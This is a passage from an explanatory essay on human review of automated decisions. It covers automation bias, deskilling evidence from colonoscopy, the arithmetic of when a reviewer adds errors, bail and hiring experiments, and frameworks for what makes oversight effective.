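Distrust leads a reviewer to reject correct outputs, which raises the false override rate. Distrust can be a reasonable response to experience. Sánchez discusses the Epic Sepsis Model, software that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who learned to dismiss the alerts would usually have been right, but would also have dismissed the real ones. The model also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, so a doctor could also err by taking the absence of an alert to mean that a patient did not have sepsis.

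People also discount advice because they think too highly of their own judgment. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants in their fact-checking experiment gave the AI's predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. The same participants made less effort when the AI was confident. People can therefore rely too little on an AI's advice and also do too little checking of their own.

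### Loss of skill

A reviewer who no longer does the underlying work may lose the ability to recognise a wrong output. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) distinguishes this loss, called deskilling, from never-skilling, in which trainees fail to develop an ability because the AI does the work that would have taught them. It also describes mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's mistakes.

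The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021 and then used it or not depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

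Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

The study did not assign centres at random to receive the AI, however, and the patients changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take many more patients from their waiting lists. The detection rate with AI in the second period is another reason for caution. Randomised trials have generally found that AI raises detection, so one would expect a rate above the original 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues propose instead that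 earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because exposure to AI had already made the doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. Their data cannot show which explanation is right. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were looking less carefully.

Even if the fall was real, it may not have been a loss of skill. These doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to find adenomas in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off.

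Such an effect can appear quickly. In a writing experiment reported in *Borrowed or kept?* (2026), people told to adopt AI output reasoned worse without it twenty minutes later than people who had never used it. Twenty minutes is too short to lose a skill through disuse, so their effort or approach to the task had probably changed. People who had to commit to their own position before consulting the AI did no worse than the group without it.

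A later trial in Norway found no significant loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then after its removal. They measured the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

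For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the original odds, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. This interval is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the comparable Polish estimate of 0.70. Neither estimate is adjusted for differences between patients. The trials also used different measures, and the Norwegian figures would not show a decline confined to very small growths. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the Norwegian trial is only weak evidence that trainees do not lose skill. Deskilling in colonoscopy is a plausible risk but not yet an established one.

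Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that doctors may be shifting their skill to other tasks. If the AI reliably spots polyps, a doctor can focus less on each video frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. That is a large exception for an overseer, because spotting what the AI missed requires the attention that the doctor has moved elsewhere.

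### Failures of the post

A caseworker with less than a minute per claim would miss errors even if they were perfectly attentive and unbiased, because reading the documents takes longer than that. Targets that reward volume, as in Robodebt, can cause caseworkers to miss errors even when they have enough time.

Other reviewers see the problem but lack the authority to act on it, and better attention or statistical training would not give them that authority. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The European Data Protection Supervisor points out that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

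Operators may be afraid to override a system even when they are formally allowed to. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate because the recommendation might later prove correct. If a caseworker overrides a refusal that she thinks is probably wrong and the override turns out badly, the mistake is hers, whereas if she confirms the refusal and that turns out badly, the software made the mistake first. If managers punish only mistaken overrides, confirming is safer for the caseworker even when it is worse for the claimant.

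Police in Durham used a tool called HART to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending, and officers frequently followed its recommendations although the decision was theirs. This may be automation bias, and the EDPS calls it a classic case, but officers would also have followed the tool often if it was usually right, or if they had to explain to a superior why they disagreed with it.

An employer could separate these explanations fairly cheaply. It could ask reviewers to mark doubtful outputs confidentially, without penalty for being wrong. If they mark wrong outputs but still approve them, they can see the errors and something about the job is stopping them from acting. If they mark few errors, the employer could give them the same files again with ample time. Errors they find only with the extra time point to the workload, and errors they still miss point to their knowledge, their attention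 or the information on the screen.

### Why one warning cannot cure both kinds of error

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias is the only psychological bias the EU's AI Act names. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of it. The Act doesn't mention algorithm aversion, an unwarranted reluctance to use a system's advice, which Laux and Ruschemeier also list among the biases that can mislead an overseer.

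The radiologists in the mammography experiment both missed wrong suggestions and overrode correct ones. Their catch rates were mostly below 25%, and when the AI's suggestion was right, they still chose the wrong category for about 20% of the mammograms (the false override rate). Radiologists often disagree over BI-RADS categories, so not every override reflects distrust of the AI. A warning to rely less on the AI might have raised both the catch rates and the false override rate.

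An example from In-Mind shows why reviewers find it hard to improve on an automated system. An AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and a doctor 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no and the two make their mistakes independently, they will disagree about 26 of every 100 patients. The AI will be right about 18 of these and the doctor about 8. A doctor who always defers to the AI leaves 10 errors, and one who always insists leaves 20. To improve on the AI, the doctor has to recognise which disagreements are among the 8, and a general warning doesn't help with that.

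Warnings can still help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of warned participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of unwarned participants. According to the paper's full title, the warning also reduced how much people adopted the AI's bias. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than identifying each one, and the participants were doing a simple classification task. The same warning could lead people to reject more good advice when the right answer is harder to see.

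Longer training does not guarantee protection either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those given advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given advice without them. The course may still have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

In the welfare office, a warning would have to be very well targeted to do more good than harm. If it made the caseworker override an extra 10% of all recommendations, without making it clearer which were wrong, the caseworker would correct 50 more errors but overturn 950 correct recommendations. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, the extra overrides reduce total errors only if the warning raises the override rate for wrong recommendations by more than 19 times as much as for right ones. The office might accept a lower ratio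 for proposed refusals, where a needless override costs it some money but a missed error may leave a family without a home.

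## Does adding a human reviewer make decisions better?

A reviewer can catch most of a system's errors and still make its decisions worse overall by changing too many correct decisions to wrong ones. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Testing this means comparing the decisions the software and the reviewer make together against those each would have made alone.

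### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the caseworker in the welfare office catches 60% of the software's wrong recommendations, which is generous for someone with less than a minute per claim, and wrongly overrides 4% of the right ones. The caseworker corrects 300 of the 500 wrong recommendations and misses 200, but also overrides 380 of the 9,500 right ones. The office finishes the month with 580 errors, 80 more than if the software had decided alone.

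A short formula gives the point at which review stops helping. Write p for the share of recommendations that are wrong, c for the catch rate and f for the false override rate. Per claim, review removes c × p errors on average and adds f × (1 − p). It reduces the total only if

f < c × p / (1 − p)

If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and the caseworker catches 60% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the caseworker wrongly overrides fewer than about 3.2% of the correct recommendations. Even a caseworker who caught every error would add more errors than they removed if they overrode more than about 5.3% of the correct recommendations.

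The obvious advice to this caseworker is to override less often. What that would achieve depends on two things that affect both rates, the caseworker's sensitivity and threshold. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes treating review as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how people pick out a signal from noise. Each file leaves the caseworker with some degree of suspicion. Wrong recommendations arouse more of it on average, but some right ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. Sensitivity is how well the caseworker's suspicion separates wrong recommendations from right ones. The threshold, which Langer and colleagues call response bias, is how much suspicion it takes before the caseworker overrides.

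In the usual version of the theory, suspicion follows one bell curve for right recommendations and another of equal width for wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. It equals z(c) − z(f), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For the caseworker, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.75), or about 2.0.

This is a good deal better than the radiologists managed in the mammography experiment with made-up AI suggestions. By the same formula, the very experienced ones had a d′ of about 0.8 and the inexperienced ones had practically none. (They were choosing among several categories, so a radiologist who spotted a wrong suggestion but then picked another wrong category counts as having missed it. The comparison is rough.)

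If the caseworker has the same sensitivity but demands more evidence before overriding a decision, the false override rate drops to 1% and the catch rate to about 37%. The caseworker then misses 313 errors and adds 95, for a total of about 408, which is fewer than the system would make without review. The caseworker catches fewer errors than before, but this is outweighed by the drop in correct decisions wrongly overridden.

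| Errors by the software alone | Caseworker's threshold | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors missed | Errors added | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Original | 60% | 4% | 200 | 380 | 580 |
| 500 | More reluctant | 37% | 1% | 313 | 95 | 408 |
| 500 | Best possible | 32% | 0.7% | 340 | 64 | 404 |
| 100 | Original | 60% | 4% | 40 | 396 | 436 |
| 100 | More reluctant | 37% | 1% | 63 | 99 | 162 |
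| 100 | Best possible | 10% | 0.05% | 90 | 5 | 95 |

However reluctant the reviewer is, no threshold brings total errors below about 404 at this sensitivity. To reduce them further, the reviewer has to tell right and wrong recommendations apart more reliably. If d′ rose to 3.0, the best threshold would leave about 213 errors.

The lower half of the table is more worrying. It assumes that the office buys better software, which makes only 100 errors a month, and that the caseworker carries on as before. The original caseworker increases the errors from 100 to 436. Even the more reluctant one, who clearly reduced errors with the old software, now adds 62 on balance. The best possible threshold requires the caseworker to override about 15 recommendations out of 10,000, and an office could reasonably question whether the 5 errors this saves each month justify a salary.

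### What the calculation leaves out

The table treats every error as equally bad. Suppose the caseworker reviews only proposed refusals, at the original rates, and 5% of them are wrong, as before. The review then does more good than harm if a wrong refusal is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrong payment, a condition that seems easy to meet. If 1% of the proposed refusals are wrong, a wrong refusal has to be more than 6.6 times as bad. When the same caseworker reviews proposed payments, the weights are reversed, and refusing valid claims could do serious damage.

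It also treats the caseworker's habits as fixed. A caseworker who rarely sees an error will probably become more reluctant to override, for the same reasons that rare errors are hard to catch. That would lower the 436, but the caseworker would also miss more of the remaining errors.

People may disagree about what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues extend their approach to unfair outputs, but note that this requires first choosing a standard of fairness. A caseworker who thinks fairness means the same refusal rate for every neighbourhood will suspect different files than one who thinks it means treating identical claims identically. The office can measure either caseworker's catch rate for unfairness only after it picks a standard.

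I think the most important omission is the source of the caseworker's suspicion. High sensitivity is hard to achieve if the caseworker sees only the file that the software has already processed. But a claimant may phone to say that her employer reported her wages twice. The caseworker then knows something the software doesn't, and their judgment on that claim is far better than assumed in the table. Averages over all claims hide such cases, and much of the disagreement about whether human review works is about how common they are.

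### Experiments that compare people, AI and both

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments came from 74 papers, selected from 5,126 that were screened. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is close to what a reviewer does.

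Vaccaro and colleagues reported each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

People often argue for human review by comparing a person who uses AI with a person working alone, which measures how much the AI helps the person. To show that the person makes the AI safer, they need to compare the two together with the AI alone. The first comparison does matter where the law forbids software to decide by itself, because an office there has to choose between a caseworker with software and a caseworker without it.

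The average loss of 0.23 also covers two quite different situations. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments shows both with almost everything else held constant:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
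| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, and the participants used the same interface. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. That fits the signal-detection account, in which the bird-watchers would have high sensitivity and the hotel-review readers low sensitivity.

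The AI's 27% error rate also makes it easier for reviewers to do more good than harm in these tasks. By the break-even formula, a reviewer with a 60% catch rate could wrongly overturn up to 22% of this AI's right answers without doing net harm, compared with 3.2% in the welfare office. An experiment with a mediocre AI can therefore make human review look better than it would be with the software an office would buy.

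There are reasons to be cautious about the averages. The experiments differed greatly, in ways that Vaccaro and colleagues could only partly explain, and researchers choose tasks that suit a laboratory. The stricter comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because taking the higher of two imperfectly measured performances gives, on average, a figure that is a little too high. This bias matters most where people and AI are about equally good, and it is unlikely to explain a loss of 0.54 where the AI was clearly ahead.

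In practice, an office may also not know whether the human or the automated system makes better decisions. The advice to use the better one alone is good only if the office has measured both.

In the 2024 results, two popular remedies, explaining the AI's output and showing how confident it was, made no significant difference. The type of task did matter. When people chose among fixed options, as reviewers mostly do, people and AI together scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination scored 0.19 higher, though this could be due to chance.

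### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

A reviewer might improve accuracy, but lawmakers often also want a person in the process to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this on people who make such decisions for a living.

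The researchers recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, to represent job performance. They also played a game in which they received money and decided how much of it to send back, to represent repaying a loan. The researchers then trained models to predict both results from personal characteristics. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left those two characteristics out.

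In the summer of 2023, researchers had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had actually performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to receive advice from a fair model and 477 to receive advice from a generic one. They told the group with the generic model that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

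The warning seems to have made little difference, since the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair model showed no gender preference, while those using the discriminatory model favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias over nationality.

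The professionals didn't defer to the machine. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They often disregarded advice, but not where it was discriminatory. In the terms used above, they had a low threshold for overriding and a low sensitivity to unfairness.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair model partly to suit their own discriminatory preferences. Their data support a weaker claim. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices, but by about the same amount whether they had a fair model, a generic model or no model. The advice and the person's own bias seem to have had additive effects, so a fair model neither reduced nor increased the bias's influence on choices.

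The professionals also earned no more with AI than without it, although most would have earned significantly more by always following either model. That last comparison probably overstates the models' performance, because the researchers trained them on the same applicants the professionals later judged, without setting any aside for testing.

In interviews and workshops afterwards, 13 of the participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for better guidance on when to override. Thirteen volunteers are too few to represent a profession, but their answers suggest that some of the failure comes from what employers tell reviewers to look for.

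### Judges who override risk scores

Researchers can use bail decisions to study how experienced people decide real cases over several years, which they can't do in a laboratory. In many American courts, software scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a crime before trial, and a judge may follow or ignore its recommendation.

These decisions are hard to evaluate because a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to misbehave. If a judge detains someone whom the software would have released, nobody finds out whether the judge was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

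*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates how much misconduct there would have been if software had chosen whom to release, while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge did. The study uses cases from a large mid-Atlantic city that assigned them to judges more or less at random. Some judges released far more people than others did, although they saw similar defendants. The behaviour of people whom only the lenient judges released gives an indication of how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

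Holding the release rate fixed lets the comparison measure sensitivity separately from the threshold. A judge scores better or worse than the software only if she is better or worse at telling who is risky. If she overrides it only because she wants to release more people, she will score the same.

On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the software and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The result depends on extrapolating from lenient judges to strict ones, but it held under several methods of extrapolation and several definitions of misconduct.

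The successful judges overrode the software about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the software didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to overreact to dramatic events. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. The successful judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

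A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems at first to contradict this. In a random half of hearings, the judge saw a recommendation from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment, either to release the person without payment or to require cash bail. In the other half, the judge decided without it. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial.

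Random assignment avoids much of the selective labels problem because both halves should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Court records show how many of these people the judge released without bail in each half. If the judge released more of them in one half, the judge must have imposed unnecessary bail on fewer people in that half, even though nobody can tell which of the people given bail would have stayed out of trouble without it.

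Seeing the tool's recommendation raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 70% of cases to about 75%, but didn't change the judge's error rate. The tool did no better alone, because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it. Of the recommendations the judge could see, the judge rejected nearly half of those for cash bail (162 of 335) but only 11% of those for release (70 of 613).

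Overrides did harm in one place, but in Dane County the judge did better than the tool. I think two differences account for most of this. The first is that the Dane County tool was weak, so a judge didn't need much insight to improve on it. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the summary of the trial's final report, found that people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores.

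The second difference is in the measurement. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge imposed it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues did not hold this rate fixed, so part of the tool's poor result may come from where its designers set the cut-off, which a county could change without involving a judge. The result also depends on how bad one considers needless cash bail compared with a mistaken release. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable only if needless bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad. For violent crime, which is much rarer, the threshold was 0.35 times. Below these thresholds the results were inconclusive, and they did not favour the tool at any value.

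The final report adds a more basic reason why review may change nothing: bail decisions may have little effect on crime. The tool's recommendations did shift decisions. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% were released without payment when the judge saw the recommendation, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Yet 28% of all defendants were charged with or otherwise recorded as committing new crimes when the judge saw the recommendation, compared with 27% when the judge did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Griffin and colleagues estimate that bail changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people. If so, even a perfect judge with a perfect tool could not have reduced crime much by setting bail differently.

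Other research on bail suggests that outside pressure shifts judges' threshold for detention more readily than it improves their judgment. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. This effect soon faded, and misconduct hardly changed. Recommendations can also shield judges from blame. In Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, advice to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, which Albright attributes to a change in the consequences judges face for such decisions.

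These influences may not last. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, studied a large Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months, a change that an experiment lasting one afternoon would have missed.

### When the reviewer knows something else

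The bail research suggests that human reviewers are useful when they have independent information. The best-known example comes from an older study of child welfare. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scored reports of possible abuse or neglect and call workers helped decide which ones to investigate. A technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong scores, and the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right.

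Besides the score, the workers had details of the allegation and could look at the family's records, which put them in a much better position than the welfare caseworker. The fault also produced scores that didn't match the records behind them, and a worker may notice such a mismatch more easily than a score that follows correctly from misleading records. The study shows that the workers could tell good scores from bad ones to some extent, which is sensitivity above zero, but it doesn't establish that their overrides left children safer overall.

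Extra information alone is also not enough to improve decisions. Every judge in the mid-Atlantic city could see the defendant and hear the lawyers, yet most of them did worse than the software. Some of what they noticed was relevant, but much of it was irrelevant. An employer who wants to benefit from independent information therefore needs to find out which reviewers use it well.

### What stronger models change

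Apart from any psychological effects, better software makes the reviewer's job harder because it leaves fewer errors to correct. As the software's error rate p falls, the break-even false override rate falls almost in proportion, from 3.2% at 500 errors to 0.6% at 100. Better software also moves more tasks into the group where the AI alone beats the person alone, which is where the 2024 meta-analysis found the largest losses.

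Newer evidence shows the same pattern with generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse the experiments with little human involvement, and they will keep adding new ones. By October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier meta-analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

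The second figure is less secure than the size of the collection suggests. Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included the AI working alone. The rest, more than 90%, cannot show whether the person improved on the machine. Leaving out eight unusual experiments also reduces the loss to 0.20. The collection includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it must be weaker than those that offices can buy today.

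The same caution applies to the large language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested in Dane County. They gave Llama 3, an open model from 2024, the same facts that the Public Safety Assessment used, and it also recommended needless cash bail more often than the judge imposed it. A current model might well do better, but it would have the same few facts about criminal history, charges and age. However well it reasoned, it could not infer from them whether the defendant had just found a place in a drug treatment programme.

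One encouraging result in *AutoAnalysis* is that combinations did better, by both comparisons, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to investigate further, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. The result fits the evidence from the courts. A caseworker who phones claimants to check their wages adds information that the software lacks, while rereading the software's file mostly adds another opportunity for error.

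Some of this advantage may be temporary. An office could feed the notes of those phone calls to the software, and a strong model would probably weigh them more consistently than a tired caseworker. Whether review is still worthwhile would then depend on which errors remain. A caseworker who talks to claimants could catch a larger share than before if the remaining errors come from facts that nobody has recorded, but would probably catch a smaller share if they come from subtle misreadings of complicated files. The office can't tell which is the case from the software's overall accuracy, so it would have to examine a sample of the remaining errors.

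## What must be true for oversight to be effective?

The caseworker who turns 500 errors a month into 580 is an overseer because the office has assigned them the job, but their oversight is not effective. Researchers disagree about whether what is missing lies in the person, the organisation around the person, the point at which the software takes human input, or the institutions that check everyone involved. Their answers also differ in how much they leave for the claimant to do, and they often leave nothing.

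### Four conditions for one person

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and set out four conditions a person must meet to do so. The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it. The third is self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhausted people lack it, as do people whose job is too dull for anyone to concentrate on. The fourth is fitting intentions. A racist who oversees a university's admissions software could meet the first three conditions and use them to reject applicants whom the software had ranked highly.

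A stop button that doesn't work or an objection that nobody reads gives the person no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. An option that is merely unattractive still counts as real.

Poland's profiling of job seekers shows why this distinction matters. Software assigned each unemployed person a category, which determined the kind of help they could get. Advisers could formally override the category, but they lacked the time to examine it and guidance on when to depart from it, and some lacked their local managers' permission. The lack of time and guidance is a failure of epistemic access, because advisers couldn't tell whether the category suited the person.

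The missing permission is harder to classify. If a manager reversed every override, the adviser could override decisions in name only, and the remedy is to change who may decide. If the manager just made life difficult for advisers who overrode decisions, they had a real but unattractive option. The failure was then in their motives, and the remedy is to change what managers reward.

The distinction also affects who takes the blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. An adviser who knew that a category was wrong, but confirmed it to avoid a reprimand, would then be responsible for the result. This is partly fair because the adviser could have helped. The account also allows several people to share responsibility, so the manager could be responsible too. But an investigator who looks only at the adviser will put them in what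 M. C. Elish called a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

The four conditions are more useful for explaining why oversight fails than for establishing that it works. The overseer must have "sufficient" knowledge, but Sterz and colleagues deliberately don't specify how much is sufficient. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study had the authority to override the software and could see and hear the defendant, yet their overrides increased misconduct. One can say they lacked epistemic access only after measuring the results.

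Sterz and colleagues list workload and training among sixteen factors that they expect to help or hinder an overseer, not among the conditions for effective oversight. Accountability, another of these factors, could do either. Overseers who have to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but if they have to file a report only when they override the software, they may stop overriding it.

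### Layers of overseers

Gaube and colleagues propose a framework that spreads oversight across an organisation in at least three layers. It came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. In the welfare office, the caseworker would belong to the real-time layer, the analyst to the systemic layer and the compliance officer to the compliance layer. In each layer, people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor again to see what changed. A caseworker who notices a third odd refusal in one week can overturn it and tell the analyst, who can check whether there are hundreds more like it.

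In the framework, having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly are separate conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must also be able to intervene, and intervention must be practicable given its cost and effort. Authority and willingness are separate conditions too, so a Polish manager's ban on overrides would count as a lack of authority whatever the adviser's motives were.

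Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for four uses, including hiring. In the hiring example, applicants record answers to interview questions, and software transcribes them and scores each applicant's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores. A hiring manager oversees individual applications, a technician watches the overall figures, and compliance officers assess whether reported problems are really unfair.

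Filling in the template revealed a risk that responsibility would be diffused. The completed form tells all the overseers to intervene at their own discretion, so each could leave a problem to another. The hiring manager's oversight also conflicts with the need to finish the task quickly. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which a manager who is supposed to invite only the best candidates also has to correct unfairness by inviting some who look weaker.

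The exercise gave the applicants nothing to do. The template's task layer covers people "directly interacting with, using, or affected by" the system, but its questions are about staff competence, authority and duties, and the hiring example describes only the hiring manager. The oversight layer covers only assigned personnel. Yet an applicant who saw the transcript could tell at once that the software had misheard her, while the technician would need figures from many applicants to detect the same fault.

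Affected people can be overseers in this framework if they also use the system. In the example on automated insulin delivery, people with type 1 diabetes check the pump's recommendations against symptoms such as shakiness, which nobody else can feel, and can switch the automation off. Elsewhere, a hospital's compliance officer may use patients' reports to order changes to a model. A welfare office could use claimants' reports in the same way, but it would have to add this to the template.

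### What the person is there to do

Sterz, Gaube and their colleagues define effectiveness as reducing risk. Crootof and colleagues describe nine reasons a policymaker might want a person in the loop. The person may correct errors, act as a backstop when the system breaks down, give reasons for decisions, or protect the dignity of the people concerned. The person may also be there to be held accountable, to show that something has been done about automation, to slow decisions down, to preserve jobs, or to connect the system with its users.

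These roles need different standards. The caseworker who adds 80 errors a month fails at correcting the software but may be good at explaining refusals. Another might show claimants more respect by phoning each one, but create a long queue. Unless the office states beforehand what the caseworker is for, it can excuse a failure in one role by pointing to another role.

Giving reasons and protecting dignity concern the claimant most directly. A claimant who knows why the office refused a claim can decide whether to accept the refusal or contest it. On the strong version of the dignity argument, human involvement in itself makes a decision more humane. On the weaker version, the person involved helps by considering individual circumstances or giving the claimant a chance to object. A caseworker who confirms every automated decision might satisfy only the strong version.

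Involving a person can also make a decision seem more legitimate without improving it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found people considered legal decisions less legitimate the more AI was involved. An office could exploit this by having a caseworker sign letters and invent reasons for the software's decisions.

### When a human answer can change the result

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify set-ups by where human input can affect the outcome. They borrow the oracle machine from the theory of computation. This is a program, T, that can pause, put a question to an outside source, f, and continue with the answer. Here f is the person, and the program and person together compute a function written T<sup>f</sup>. A question is a "real query" only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. (Stopping the program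 without an output doesn't count.)

In trivial monitoring, the program makes no real queries. The person can stop the program, but if it finishes, its output is the same whoever was watching. In an endpoint action, the program makes one real query at the end and outputs the answer. In involved interaction, it makes more than one real query, possibly without limit, and does more work between them. Computer scientists call an endpoint action a many-one reduction and involved interaction a Turing reduction.

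Oversight is trivial monitoring if the welfare caseworker can only block a refusal, and an endpoint action if the caseworker can turn the refusal into a payment. It would be involved interaction if the software asked during the assessment whether an employer had reported the same wages twice, then asked further questions depending on the answer.

Chiodo and colleagues expect the three types to fail in different ways:

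| Set-up | Likely failures |
|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | The person gets tired, defers to the machine or lacks the courage to stop it |
| Endpoint action | A confusing screen, a biased judgment or too little time spoils the only human decision |
| Involved interaction | Roles become unclear, small biases accumulate, and many exchanges may hardly change the result |

The fatal Uber crash has been used as an example of trivial monitoring. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without requiring anything of the safety driver. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before, which is about as long as a person takes to react. The driver should have been watching the road, but the warning came too late to make up for her inattention. The label fits loosely, because she could also take the wheel, not just stop the program.

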